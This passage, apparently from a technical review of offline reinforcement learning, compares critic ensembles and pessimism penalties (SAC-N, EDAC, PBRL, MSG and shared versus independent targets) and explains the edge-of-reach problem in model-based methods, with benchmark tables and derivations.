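computed at recorded actions, where η sets the strength. The ideal would be to maximize the variance in the direction where it is smallest, but that is expensive to compute. EDAC instead maximizes the total variance, which amounts to shrinking the average gradient. In three dimensions, evenly spread gradients would give a standard deviation of 0.29 after a step of 0.5, more than three times the earlier limit.

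The total variance can be large even if one direction has none. If half the critics slope one way and half slope the opposite way, their predictions still change by the same amount for any step at right angles to both slopes. The loss still works because, when the average gradient is zero, the critics can't all slope upwards in the same direction. To a first approximation, no movement of the policy can then raise the lowest prediction.

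At that extreme, however, the policy would have little reason to leave the recorded actions, however poor they were, so η must not be too large. An and colleagues varied it on the hopper with the number of critics fixed at 50:

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| medium-expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
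| medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| full-replay | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |

With η = 0, the method is SAC-N with 50 critics. On the medium and expert data, turning on the diversity loss raised the score from near zero to expert level without adding critics or training longer. Lack of diversity was therefore the bottleneck on those datasets, and using hundreds of critics had compensated for it with far more computation. On the replay data, 50 critics were already enough without the loss. On the random data, the loss only lowered the score, as one would expect if it ties the policy to random actions.

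EDAC averaged slightly higher than SAC-N over the 18 locomotion datasets, using only 50 critics for the hopper and 10 for the other robots. More critics could not always replace diversity. On the 25 human demonstrations of twirling a pen, EDAC scored 52.1 with 20 critics, while SAC-N scored 9.5 after a search over ensembles of up to 200. But EDAC needed a weight of η = 1,000 on its diversity term for this result, so the right weight varies greatly between tasks.

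The sum over pairs of critics can be computed from the sum of all the gradients, so the work grows only in proportion to N. On hopper-medium, a thousand training steps took 31 seconds with EDAC, 44 seconds with SAC-N using 500 critics, and 21 seconds with plain SAC. EDAC used 1.8 gigabytes of memory and SAC-N used 5.1. Graphics cards run the critics in parallel, which is why 250 times as many critics only doubled SAC's running time.

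EDAC saves less memory when the inputs are large, because it has to compute a gradient for every critic and then differentiate through it. On a four-legged robot whose states and actions total 119 dimensions, Nikulin and colleagues found that EDAC with 10 critics used 2.9 gigabytes, more than the 2.5 gigabytes that SAC-N used with 50.

Diversity does not seem to remove the need for long training either. Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, reran EDAC for one million steps instead of three million. It scored 3.4 on halfcheetah-expert and 33.7 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 106.8 and 101.0 in the original runs. The code and the simulator version also differed, so the shorter training may not explain the whole gap.

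### Larger batches

Nikulin and colleagues kept SAC-N's loss but increased the batch size from 256 to 10,000 transitions per training step. Their method, LB-SAC, also multiplies the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the networks' weights, by 6.25, the square root of the factor by which the batch size grew. The table covers the 18 locomotion datasets. Time is the number of minutes until the score first came within two points of the published one, and memory is for the most demanding dataset.

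| Method | Critics per dataset | Average number of critics | Average score | Average time | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 10–500 | 131 | 84.5 | 184 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 10–50 | 23 | 85.2 | 167 | 1.8 |
| LB-SAC | 2–50 | 16 | 86.4 | 50 | 5.4 |

(The times for SAC-N and EDAC are averages of the individual results that Nikulin and colleagues list; their own table has these two averages the wrong way round.)

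LB-SAC matched the other methods' scores with the fewest critics and without a diversity loss term, in less than a third of the time. It did not save memory. The score differences are too small to matter, especially since the number of critics was chosen separately for different datasets in all three methods.

To explain the result, Nikulin and colleagues compared how much the critics disagreed about random actions and about recorded ones. The ratio of the first to the second grew during training, and grew faster with larger batches. They suspected that large batches only speed up a process that happens anyway. To test this, they trained SAC-N on two datasets with ordinary batches and the same number of critics as LB-SAC, but for ten million steps instead of one million. Its ratio eventually became similar to LB-SAC's.

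This suggests that training time was also a bottleneck. A small ensemble can become as pessimistic as a large one if it trains for long enough, and SAC-N's many critics partly made up for stopping training early. Large batches speed up training because the hardware processes them in parallel, not because they need less computation. A million steps with the large batch process ten billion transitions, about four times as many as ten million ordinary steps. A higher learning rate alone didn't help. When Nikulin and colleagues raised it but kept the batch size at 256, training on walker2d-medium-expert stalled.

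The explanation fits hopper-medium less well. Large batches with 50 critics failed there, and increasing the batch size further brought diminishing returns. Nikulin and colleagues solved the problem with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a network to a standard size. After they added it to the critics, 25 critics were enough.

On the hardest dataset, faster training was not enough, and the critics' values away from the data also had to change. EDAC changes them by modifying the loss, while layer normalization does so by modifying the network. Like a large η, layer normalization can make a policy too cautious on easier data. It lowered the score on halfcheetah-medium by almost ten points.

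### Training the critics on unseen actions

SAC-N's critics never receive a target for an action outside the dataset, so their disagreement there is a by-product of training on other actions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critics on unseen actions directly. Their method, PBRL, has ten critics, each with its own target. For recorded transitions, the target subtracts a small multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the value of the next action. PBRL also draws ten actions from the current policy in each recorded state. No data shows where these actions lead, so PBRL invents a target for each critic:

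$$y_k = Q_k(s,\hat a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,\sigma(s,\hat a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the sampled action and σ is the standard deviation across the critics. The weight $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ starts at 5 and falls to 0.2 during training. Any target below zero becomes zero.

The weight, rather than the number of critics, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose ten critics average 110 for an unseen action, with a standard deviation of 5. At the initial weight, their targets average 85. All ten targets drop by the same amount, so fitting them does not reduce the disagreement between critics, and the next update can lower the values again. The decline continues until training on similar recorded actions raises the values or the targets reach zero.

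Bai and colleagues found that penalizing only the targets for recorded transitions was not enough. They also tried several general ways to restrain the critics, including penalties on large network weights, but none worked as well as sampling unseen actions. Giving every unseen action a target of zero made the critics far too pessimistic, because training a network to predict zero for one action also lowers its predictions for similar recorded actions.

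PBRL averaged 74.4 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL in the same experiments. A version that makes the critics more varied by adding a different fixed, random network to each one's output averaged 76.7, a further sign that diversity helps. Six critics were enough for reasonable results. On hopper-medium, PBRL with ten critics scored 75.3 after one million steps, though scores differed widely between runs. SAC-N with 50 critics scored 7.3 on the same dataset after three million steps.

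Ten critics can therefore be enough if they are trained directly on the actions the policy prefers, but PBRL did not match the larger ensembles overall. On the same 15 datasets, An and colleagues' published scores average 82.5 for SAC-N and 82.9 for EDAC, after three times as many training steps as PBRL. Using fewer critics also did not make PBRL fast, because it has to evaluate all the sampled actions. A thousand steps took 52 seconds, compared with 30 for CQL on the same hardware.

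PBRL's theoretical support has a gap like MOPO's. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the ensemble's standard deviation is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+c}$, where $n$ is the number of times the dataset contains the action in that state and $c$ is a constant. Bai and colleagues also prove that, in environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, such a penalty is at least as large as the error in the Bellman target. But the proof requires the correct target for each unseen action, which can't be computed without the missing transitions. PBRL instead uses the critic's own penalized prediction, which the theorem does not cover.

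### Fewer critics with some imitation

A small ensemble may also suffice if something else keeps the policy near the data. Beeson and Montana (2024), in *Balancing Policy Constraint and Ensemble Size in Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added imitation to the policy's objective. In one version, the policy maximizes

$$\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s,\pi(s)) - \nu\,\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2,$$

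where $a$ is the recorded action and ν is the strength of imitation. The values are first divided by their average size so that the same ν works for tasks with different reward scales.

On hopper-medium-expert, Beeson and Montana varied the strength of imitation, ν, and the number of critics, N. Weak imitation required a large ensemble, while stronger imitation let a smaller one perform as well. When ν and N were both large, the policy became too cautious. They then used ten critics and one million steps throughout and reported results on a par with the best methods. They chose ν for each task but kept it the same across datasets of different quality. This is more realistic than choosing N for each dataset, because users often don't know how good their data is.

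Beeson and Montana argue that a smaller ensemble is enough because a constrained policy exposes the critics to fewer distant actions, so the critics disagree more about them. But the critics receive targets only for recorded actions, whatever the policy does, so the constraint can affect them only through the next actions whose values enter those targets. The constraint also directly stops the policy from reaching actions that the critics overrate, so a weaker penalty would be enough even if disagreement had not changed. Beeson and Montana's results show that imitation can replace most of the critics, but not how much of the reduction comes from greater disagreement.

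Zheng's method, EDTD7, adds 10 to 20 critics and EDAC's diversity loss to TD7, which combines imitation with learned representations of states and actions. Imitation brings back the kind of constraint that An and colleagues wanted to avoid, but EDTD7 keeps the imitation term weak.

After one million steps, EDTD7 scored 101.1 on hopper-medium-replay, while TD7 scored 76.7. Both scored about 109 on halfcheetah-expert, so the ensemble contributed little there, although EDAC alone had failed on that dataset in the same number of steps. Zheng also found that 20 critics were not always better than 10, because the larger penalty was too strong for some datasets.

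### Critics that share most of their weights

If diversity matters more than the number of critics, separate networks may be wasteful, because each one has to learn the same basic facts about the robot. The simplest way to share this knowledge is to give one network several output layers, or heads, but the heads tend to make similar predictions. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the members differ in every layer. Each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$, and member $k$ uses

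$$W_k = W \circ (v_k u_k^\top),$$

where $v_k$ and $u_k$ are two vectors belonging to that member and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In effect, each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs in its own way. The entries of the vectors start as random signs, so the members differ from the beginning without a diversity loss.

Ten separate critics have 655,360 weights in a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, while the shared version has 70,656. On hopper-medium, the shared version took 18 seconds and 0.97 gigabytes of memory for a thousand training steps, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes for PBRL on the same hardware. The shared version is faster partly because it updates the policy once for every two critic updates.

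The method averaged 83.6 on the 15 datasets that Bai and colleagues used. Nguyen and colleagues report 71.2 for EDAC, but they limited it to ten critics. With its original settings, EDAC averages 82.9 on those datasets, so the new method roughly matches it with much less computation. The new method's policy objective also includes an imitation term. On walker2d-medium-expert, removing this term and the entropy bonus lowered the score only from 112.9 to 109.6, but on expert data, training became unstable without the imitation term.

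Its main weakness is extreme sensitivity to the number of members, as the results on walker2d-medium-expert show:

| Members | Score | Average predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

SAC-N with 20 separate critics scored 116.7 on this dataset. The formula for the minimum can't explain the collapse, because the multiple of the standard deviation it subtracts rises by only about 20% between 10 and 20 members. The shared matrix is a more likely cause, because an update that lowers one member's prediction also changes the others. This may make pessimism compound, which separate networks prevent. Other ways of sharing weights also did worse than separate networks in a different ensemble method, described in the next section.

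Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of ensemble members for each dataset by random search between 2 and 20. Someone without a simulator could perhaps spot runs with absurd predicted values, but would have no direct way to tell which of the remaining settings gives the best policy.

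## How can a pessimistic ensemble of critics become optimistic?

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics towards one shared target that already includes the penalty. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that, under this common design, the penalties can combine into a bonus for some states, making the ensemble's estimate higher than it would have been with no penalty. They recommend giving each critic its own target and applying the penalty only when updating the policy.

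### Shared and independent targets

Their analysis uses the mean minus one standard deviation instead of SAC-N's minimum. For a recorded transition that ends in state $s'$, let $a'$ be the policy's action there, and let $m$ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the critics' predictions for $(s',a')$. The two kinds of target are

$$\text{shared:}\;\; y = r + \gamma\,(m - \sigma) \qquad\qquad \text{independent:}\;\; y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a').$$

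In both versions the policy uses the mean of the trained critics minus their standard deviation, but only independent targets carry disagreement about distant states into that standard deviation. Suppose the critics agree about the next few steps but disagree about a state twenty steps ahead. With independent targets, each critic passes its own value for the distant state back through its own targets, so the critics also disagree about the present state. With shared targets, they all receive the same number. The distant disagreement lowers that number but does not make the critics disagree about the present state.

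### Spread first or propagation first

Ghasemipour and colleagues compare the two versions for networks of infinite width, whose training has an exact solution. Let $X$ be the recorded state-action pairs and $X'$ the recorded next states paired with the policy's actions. Once critic $i$ has fitted its targets $Y_i$ at $X$, its predictions at $X'$ are

$$Q_i(X') = C\,Y_i + e_i.$$

The matrix entry $C_{pq}$ is the change in the prediction for next pair $p$ when the target for recorded pair $q$ rises by 1. All critics share the same $C$, but the error $e_i$ differs between critics because it is the remaining effect of each critic's random starting weights at inputs the data does not cover.

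Predictions feed into the next round's targets, and those targets feed into the next predictions. The matrix $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$ adds up the effects of all the rounds. With $R$ for the recorded rewards, the final estimates at $X'$ are

$$\text{independent:}\;\; BCR - \mathrm{std}_i\big(B e_i\big) \qquad\qquad \text{shared:}\;\; BCR - B\;\mathrm{std}_i\big(e_i\big).$$

The term $BCR$ is the estimate without a penalty. Independent targets propagate each critic's error and then take the standard deviation of the results, whereas shared targets take the standard deviation of the errors before propagating it. A standard deviation is never negative, so the penalty from independent targets cannot raise the estimate. With shared targets, $B$ multiplies the standard deviations, and some of its entries may be negative, in which case the penalty can raise the estimate.

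Ordinary extrapolation can produce negative entries. A straight line through the values at 0 and 1, f(0) and f(1), predicts 2f(1) − f(0) at 2. Lowering f(0) by one therefore raises the prediction at 2 by one.

In an example with two transitions and γ = 0.5, the only nonzero entry of $C$ is $C_{12} = -0.8$. The critics' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the first next state and 1 at the second. With shared targets, the penalty at the second next state lowers the second transition's target by 0.5. Because $C_{12}$ is negative, this raises the prediction at the first next state by 0.4. Subtracting the standard deviation of 0.1 at the first next state leaves a bonus of 0.3.

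With independent targets, a critic's total error at the first next state is $e_1 - 0.4\,e_2$. If the two errors are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2}$, and the estimate falls by 0.41. If they are correlated, the estimate falls by between 0.3 and 0.5.

Stronger pessimism does not fix the problem, because subtracting two standard deviations instead of one in the shared targets doubles the bonus to 0.6. Switching to SAC-N's minimum does not fix it either, because the same algebra applies, with the lowest critic's shortfall below the mean in place of the standard deviation.

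Shared targets can also make the penalty too large. If $C_{12}$ were +0.8, the shared penalty would be 0.5, against 0.41 for the independent one, and whenever $B$ has no negative entries the shared penalty is at least as large. The difference can become large over many steps. Suppose each prediction in a long chain of states depends only on the next target, with a weight of 1, and every state has an independent error of the same size. With γ = 0.99, the shared penalty approaches 100 standard deviations, while the independent penalty approaches about 7.

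"Pessimistic" here means lower than the critics' average, so a pessimistic estimate can still be higher than the true value. Taking the minimum across critics or giving each critic an independent target does little to correct errors that all the critics share.

### From the theorem to real networks

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics to check that the bonus does not require a contrived example. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, each state and each action was a vector of 30 random numbers, and the discount factor γ was 0.5. They discarded runs in which the values would diverge. In 221 of the runs, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one of the next state-action pairs.

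That figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs on a robot. In the simulation, the next states and rewards don't depend on the actions, and a run counts even if only one of its 25 pairs received a bonus. But even a rare bonus may do harm, because training steers the policy towards actions with high estimated values.

The theorem also assumes a fixed policy and critics that fit their targets completely in every round. Real algorithms take a single gradient step per round while the policy keeps changing. Infinite width is the most doubtful assumption, and some of the evidence against it comes from Ghasemipour and colleagues themselves.

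They built a toy task in which a point moves along a line and earns a reward near the right-hand end. They deleted all data from the middle third and evaluated a policy that always moves right. An ensemble should be uncertain to the left of the gap, because the policy still has to cross it, and fairly certain to the right. An ensemble of 64 independent critics of ordinary width showed this pattern. The lower bounds from shared targets roughly matched it too, with no sign of a bonus.

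When they widened the networks in the way the theorem assumes, the spread shrank and the pattern disappeared. They suspect this happened because such networks cannot learn features from data. An alternative scaling that allows feature learning kept the pattern even in the widest networks they tried. The theorem therefore describes networks whose uncertainty estimates are less useful than those of the networks people train. It proves that shared targets can fail, but experiments are needed to find out whether they fail in practice.

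### MSG

The method that Ghasemipour and colleagues propose is MSG, short for Model Standard-deviation Gradients. It trains $N$ separate critics towards independent targets, with no penalty in any of them. The policy then changes so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[m(s,a) - b\,\sigma(s,a)\big],$$

where $b$ was 4 or 8 in the D4RL experiments. These are large multiples. By the formula for the minimum, SAC-N would need about 19,000 critics to subtract four standard deviations. But SAC-N's penalty enters every target and accumulates, whereas MSG subtracts its penalty once, from critics whose spread already reflects uncertainty about later steps.

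As a second safeguard, MSG adds CQL's extra term to each critic's loss, with weight α and the unseen actions drawn from the current policy. This term applies no matter how much the critics agree.

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, MSG performed about as well as CQL, and going from 4 critics to 64 made no noticeable difference. MSG stood out on AntMaze. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over runs, and the α used for each result.

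| AntMaze dataset | 4 critics | α | 64 critics | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 98.6 ± 1.4 | 1.0 | 97.8 ± 1.2 | 0.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 76.6 ± 7.6 | 0.5 | 81.8 ± 3.0 | 1.0 |
| medium-play | 83.0 ± 7.1 | 0.1 | 89.6 ± 2.2 | 0.5 |
| medium-diverse | 83.0 ± 6.2 | 0.5 | 88.6 ± 2.6 | 0.5 |
| large-play | 46.8 ± 14.7 | 0.5 | 72.6 ± 7.0 | 0 |
| large-diverse | 58.2 ± 9.6 | 0.1 | 71.4 ± 12.2 | 0.1 |

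The best earlier result listed for large-play was 39.6, from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating unseen actions. MSG beat it by only half a standard deviation with four critics, but by a clear margin with 64.

More critics helped mainly in the large mazes. Part of the reason may be that a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. An estimate from four normally distributed values is typically off by about 40%, and one from 64 values by about 9%. MSG multiplies that estimate by 4 or 8, and the policy moves towards actions where the estimate is too small. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that small ensembles were more sensitive to the other settings, particularly in the large mazes.

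Eleven of the twelve results in the table used the CQL-style term, so they are not evidence for the ensemble penalty alone. The exception is the result with 64 critics on large-play, one of the two hardest datasets, where the best setting was α = 0, which removes the term. Setting α too high hurt performance more than leaving the term out, except when there was only one critic and so no disagreement to penalize.

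Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the term can be necessary when the data is narrow, such as expert demonstrations, or when the task has chaotic dynamics, as in hopper or walker2d, where a small departure from the data can greatly reduce the return. An ensemble's spread on an unseen action depends on what the critics learned from other actions. If the data contains no bad actions, the critics have no examples from which to learn that such actions have low value, and they may all assign a mistake nearly as high a value as the expert's choice.

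On control tasks from RL Unplugged, a collection of offline datasets separate from D4RL, the same algorithm matched or beat the best earlier methods on every task except humanoid running, with networks about a sixtieth of the size.

### Shared targets on the benchmarks

To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of MSG's code so that the critics shared a target. They tried two shared targets, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation and the minimum. Both failed completely on AntMaze, with 4 critics and with 64. On locomotion with 4 critics, the standard-deviation variant did worse than a single critic, while the minimum roughly matched MSG, though results in the paper's appendix are less favorable to the minimum. Increasing the number of critics to 64 clearly lowered the minimum's scores on 7 of 12 locomotion datasets but left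 MSG's unchanged.

Ghasemipour and colleagues call shared targets "fundamentally ill-formed", which seems to contradict the success of SAC-N. SAC-N relies on a shared minimum alone, and it improved on locomotion data as An and colleagues added critics. Shared targets can produce a bonus in principle, but evidently they don't always do so often enough to matter.

The two locomotion results conflict less than they appear to. An and colleagues chose the ensemble size for each dataset. A fixed ensemble of 64 is several times larger than their usual choice for halfcheetah and walker2d, but too small for much of the hopper data. The variant in the MSG experiments could also include the CQL-style term, and extra critics had made CQL itself worse. Each setting had only two runs, which is few for tasks where results vary so much.

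The failure on AntMaze is harder to attribute to an overly large penalty, because the shared minimum also failed there with four critics, when it subtracts only about one standard deviation. But we can't tell from the failure whether the values were too high or too low.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, agree that shared targets fail on AntMaze but give the opposite reason, that such targets are too pessimistic. Their method, RO2O, trains a policy offline and then continues training it online with the same algorithm. It uses ten critics throughout, with a shared minimum on locomotion tasks and independent targets on AntMaze.

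Wen and colleagues report that independent targets also did much better on AntMaze in their experiments. This is the nearest thing to a replication, but not a clean one, because RO2O adds imitation on AntMaze and also penalizes unseen actions near the data. They attribute the result partly to exploration, since an overly cautious policy does not try enough new actions once it goes online. That cannot explain why the shared variants of MSG failed, because they never went online.

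Excessive pessimism could still cause an offline failure. In AntMaze, the only reward comes at the goal. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 200 steps away has a discounted value of 0.13, and an average penalty of about 0.0016 per step would cancel it. The policy also has to join pieces of different trajectories. If the critics disagree most at these joins, a penalty that accumulates is largest on the routes that lead to the goal.

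The size of the penalties makes this explanation more plausible. MSG's multiples of the standard deviation, 4 and 8, were chosen for a penalty that applies once, but the shared variant with an explicit standard deviation apparently used them in every target. If the critics' standard deviation is σ at every action the policy takes, subtracting 4σ at each step lowers the values by nearly 400σ. On locomotion, the results get worse as the multiple grows. The minimum of four critics subtracts about 1.1 standard deviations and did reasonably well, while the minimum of 64 subtracts about 2.3 and did worse. The variant that subtracts 4 or 8 did worse than a single critic.

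That ordering is consistent with the theorem's explanation too, because a bonus grows with the multiple just as a penalty does. Comparing the critics' predicted values with the policy's real returns in the failed runs would distinguish a bonus from excessive pessimism. Values far above the returns would suggest a bonus, or at least a penalty too weak to prevent exploitation, while values far below them would suggest excessive pessimism.

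### Shared targets with a light penalty

Later methods have made shared targets work in mazes. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) trains ten critics towards a shared target, the ensemble's mean minus ρ standard deviations. It credits this target to Ghasemipour and colleagues, who in fact argued against it. The policy is a diffusion model trained to stay close to the recorded actions. The method averaged about 77 on the six AntMaze datasets in the table above, against 74 for MSG with 4 critics and 84 with 64. In the large mazes it scored 50.3 and 55.3, well below MSG with 64 critics.

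*Diffusion Actor-Critic* uses ρ between 0 and 2 and recommends the smallest ρ that keeps the value estimates from diverging, on the grounds that the policy already avoids unfamiliar actions. It therefore relies much less on the penalty than SAC-N or MSG do. Its policy update uses the average of the critics' gradients, without a penalty.

The formulas for infinitely wide networks suggest why staying near the data helps. If the policy's action in a next state is exactly the recorded one, the critics have already fitted that state-action pair. Their errors $e_i$ are therefore zero there, and the corresponding row of $C$ has a single 1 and no negative entries, so neither a bonus nor an excessive penalty can start at that pair. Both become possible as the policy moves away from the recorded actions.

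*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the same target, with ten critics and ρ = 0.5, for its own method and most of the methods it compares. It tests them on OGBench, a newer suite of offline tasks. On OGBench's large ant maze, the new method reached the goal in 81% of attempts. ReBRAC, an older and simpler method that adds an imitation term, reached it in 94% with the same critics. The datasets differ from D4RL's, so these figures can't be compared with MSG's, but they show that a method with shared targets can solve a large maze when something else constrains the policy.

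In July 2026, *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* reused this critic design and had the highest average success rate among the methods it compared on 40 OGBench tasks. Both works set ρ to 0 in humanoid mazes, the first because this worked better in the large humanoid maze. That fits the view that shared penalties are too pessimistic over long distances, although removing the penalty would also remove a bonus.

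### Cheaper ensembles

Independent targets require a lot of compute if every critic is a separate network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tested three designs from supervised learning in which ensemble members share most of their weights. A multi-head network has one body and a separate output for each member. A multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) network takes $N$ copies of the input at once and returns $N$ predictions. A batch ensemble shares weights in the same way as the critics of Nguyen and colleagues. The table shows training speed relative to a single critic with the CQL-style term.

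| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

With 64 members, a multi-head network trains eight times as fast as separate networks. On the same hardware, CQL ran at 0.27, so four separate critics are still faster than CQL. Compute is a serious objection only for large ensembles or large networks.

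On locomotion, the low-compute designs were competitive with established methods, and batch ensembles did best among them. On AntMaze, all three were unreliable and failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. Sharing weights may defeat the purpose of independent targets, which is to propagate each critic's errors separately back through many steps. Members that share layers can end up with similar errors, and their disagreement then no longer reflects the uncertainty about distant parts of the maze.

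## Why do penalized methods fail when the dynamics model is perfect?

In MOPO's theory, a policy trained in a perfect dynamics model needs no penalty and loses no return. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. Scores on hopper and walker2d collapsed. Sims and colleagues attribute this to short rollouts, which end in states whose values are used to train the critic but are never updated. They conclude that the usual penalties had mainly been compensating for this problem rather than for model errors.

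### Replacing the model with the simulator

The experiment kept the usual procedure, in which SAC trains on short rollouts from recorded states, except that the simulator supplied the next states and rewards. With a perfect model there is no disagreement, so every disagreement penalty is zero, and methods that differ only in their penalty become the same algorithm. Sims and colleagues compared that algorithm with MOBILE, whose penalty measures disagreement about value. The table also includes RAVL, the method they propose instead.

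| Dataset | MOBILE, learned models | No penalty, simulator | RAVL, learned models | RAVL, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
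| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Performance suffered much less on halfcheetah than on the other robots, and Sims and colleagues don't explain why. Their listed RAVL settings use five-step rollouts on halfcheetah and one-step rollouts on the hopper and walker2d datasets in the table. If the runs without a penalty used the same lengths, the difference could come from rollout length as much as from the robot. On hopper-medium-replay, the standard deviation across runs was 32.2, so some runs probably did quite well.

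Another test, on walker2d-medium-expert, blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though the penalty weight λ was retuned for the intermediate models.

MOPO's penalty, which measures predicted noise, is zero in the simulator only because D4RL's dynamics are deterministic. It would not be zero in an environment with random dynamics, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen there.

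### States at the edge of reach

Imagine a corridor with positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent can stay where it is or move one position to the right, and there is no reward anywhere. The dataset contains only position 0, and rollouts last two steps:

| Position | Earliest step at which a rollout reaches it | Critic uses its value in targets | Critic trains its value |
|---|---|---|---|
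| 0 | start | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 (the last) | yes | no |
| 3 | never | no | no |

The problem arises at position 2. When a rollout moves from 1 to 2, the Bellman target for that move includes the critic's value at 2. But the rollout ends there, so no stored transition starts at 2 and no update corrects that value. If the critic's random initial weights put it at 50, moving right looks worth 49.5 from position 1 and 49.0 from position 0, even though the true value is zero. Position 1 doesn't have this problem because, although some rollouts end there, others continue from it and train its value.

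Sims and colleagues call a state like position 2 an edge-of-reach state. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy π is in state $s$ after $t$ steps of a rollout that starts from the dataset. With deterministic dynamics and rollouts of $k$ steps, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and all } t < k.$$

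The paper's formula checks only steps 1 to $k-1$, which would wrongly include some starting states. The version here matches the paper's explanation in words, which excludes any state reachable in fewer than $k$ steps. For random dynamics, the paper uses a small threshold instead of zero.

Errors at these states spread back to the rest of the rollout. Ni and colleagues extend a result from Sims and colleagues to bound the error in the critic's value at the start of an $H$-step rollout:

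$$\big|Q(s_0,a_0) - Q^\pi(s_0,a_0)\big| \le \sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\epsilon.$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the policy's correct value in the model, ε is the critic's error at the last state, and the $\delta_j$ are the critic's errors in fitting its targets along the rollout. With γ = 0.99, about 95% of ε can reach the start of a five-step rollout, but less than 1% can in a 500-step rollout.

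This alone would not make the values explode, since the value at position 2 would stay at 50 if the critic were a table. But a neural network uses the same weights for all positions, so raising the value at position 1 may also raise it at position 2, which then raises the next target for position 1. Suppose each increase of 1 at position 1 raises the value at position 2 by 1.05. After discounting, each increase is about 4% larger than the last, and after roughly 600 rounds of updates the increases are ten billion times their original size.

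The same thing happens in model-free learning, where the untrained values belong to unfamiliar actions in recorded states. A dynamics model seemed to solve this problem by letting the policy try those actions and see where they lead, but the problem reappears at the last state of a short rollout, where the policy never tries any action.

On a real robot, the boundary is less sharp than in the corridor. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so the critic rarely trains on the exact state where a rollout ends. The accuracy of its value estimate there depends on whether it has trained on similar states. A one-step rollout with an ordinary action will usually end near a state in the dataset, but one with a violent action may not.

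MOPO's guarantee does not cover this problem because it concerns the policy's return over an unlimited rollout in the model. The algorithm ends each rollout after a few steps and uses the critic to estimate the remaining return, and the bound has no term for errors in that estimate.

### Correcting 0.4% of the values

To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a task in which an agent moves on a plane. Each action is a displacement added to the agent's position, and rollouts start at random points in a square with sides of length 4. A full episode lasts 30 steps, but training used 10-step rollouts generated with the true dynamics. In these rollouts, the agent could not reach points more than ten moves from the square, and it could reach a band just inside that limit only on its last step.

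Performance improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to head toward places it had not visited, whose values the critic could overestimate. After about 160 epochs it reached the edge-of-reach band, the predicted values grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

They then repeated the training, but supplied the correct value whenever the critic needed one for an edge-of-reach state. The values stayed stable and the policy learned the task, although they corrected the values of only 0.4% of states over the whole of training. Because nothing else differed between the two runs, this is strong evidence that wrong values at edge-of-reach states caused the failure. The 0.4% comes from the corrected run, in which the policy had no incentive to seek out those states, so it doesn't measure how often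 the failing policy reached them.

### Imagined rewards on D4RL

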